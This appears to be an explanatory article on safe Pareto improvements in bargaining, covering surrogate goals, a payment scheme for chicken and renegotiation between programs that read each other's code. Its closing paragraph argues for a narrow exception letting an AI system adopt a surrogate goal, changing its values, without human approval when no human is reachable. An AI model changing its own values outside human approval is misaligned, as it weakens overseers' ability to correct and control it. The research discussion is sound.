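Safe Pareto improvements require a harmless substitute for the conflict. Clifton gives the example of a simulated war. Suppose a territory is worth 10, the first country would win it 60% of the time, and each side would lose 2 by fighting. A real war is then worth 4 to the first country and 2 to the second, while a simulated war with the same odds is worth 6 and 4. Both sides have to trust the simulator and honour its result.

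A surrogate goal does something similar for threats. An agent starts to care about another outcome that doesn't harm its original goals, and responds to threats involving that outcome as it would to ordinary threats. If these threats are slightly easier to carry out, a threatener should prefer them, and a failed threat does little harm. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it the following year.

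Ordinary chicken has no obvious harmless substitute for a crash, but the players can create one with money. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use a version in which a crash gives each player −9, mutual swerving gives each 3, and a player who goes straight alone gets 5 while the other gets 1. The players first play a symbolic game, without cars. Whatever the result, they then choose a real outcome worth 6 in total and make payments so that each ends up with their payoff from the symbolic game. If that game ends in a crash, their payoffs must total −18, so they pay 24 to an outsider.

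The outsider buys the right to that payment in advance. If each player goes straight one time in six, they crash on average once in 36 games, so the right is worth 24/36, or about 0.67, per game. The players split this price and keep it whether or not they crash, and a crash still costs them as much as before. If the price is fair, their combined average payoff rises from 5.33 to 6, the most the game allows.

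The scheme needs an outsider who is willing to bet and cannot influence play. It also needs players who can pay large sums and cannot avoid paying. The players must not make other commitments before the sale, since they could use them to raise the price by making a crash more likely.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested other methods on 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Letting players pay each other made safe improvements considerably more common and more valuable, but it also made agreeing on one harder, because the players could bargain over how to divide the gain. Other recent work relaxes the conditions. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies promises that others can verify after the fact, and *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers someone who chooses which game other people will play.

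### Getting both sides to accept an improvement

An improvement that benefits both sides can still fail if they insist on different versions of it. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé offer a partial solution for programs that read each other's code. Each program works out what would happen if both followed their original plans. If those plans clash, each proposes a better outcome, and they adopt it only if their proposals match. In the scheduling example, two programs with clashing plans could fall back on the third slot, which gives each principal 1 instead of 0.

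More generally, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player should be willing to accept a fallback that gives it at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. In the scheduling game this is 1, the same as a player gets by giving way. They also show that players may do no better than this fallback. The fallback therefore makes a clash no worse for either player than giving way, but still leaves both well short of the average of 2 they could get by tossing a coin for the first two slots.

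The proof assumes that the programs can verify each other's code precisely and that players don't expect punishment for being willing to renegotiate. The second assumption matters because the option to renegotiate may encourage higher demands. If a country knows that a clash will be harmless, it may tell its representative to demand the desert more often, which gives its rival a reason to refuse renegotiation.

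DiGiovanni discusses two possible safeguards. One requires an agent to make the same demands whether or not its partner joins the arrangement. The other, stricter safeguard requires the agent to make the demands it would have made if it had known in advance that its partner wouldn't join. For example, an agent that demands 60% from everyone, but would have demanded only 50% without the prospect of a safety net, satisfies the first safeguard but not the second. Researchers haven't settled whether the stricter safeguard is necessary.

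The race may return in another form, because the order in which an agent makes commitments may matter. DiGiovanni thinks that advanced systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without outside help, but that a hasty commitment could rule them out. Surrogate goals, for instance, may work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. Developers could also rule out safe Pareto improvements by accident. For example, a seemingly sensible rule that an AI system must never change its values without human approval would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal if no human could be reached. DiGiovanni suggests a narrow exception for that case, and plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out such improvements.
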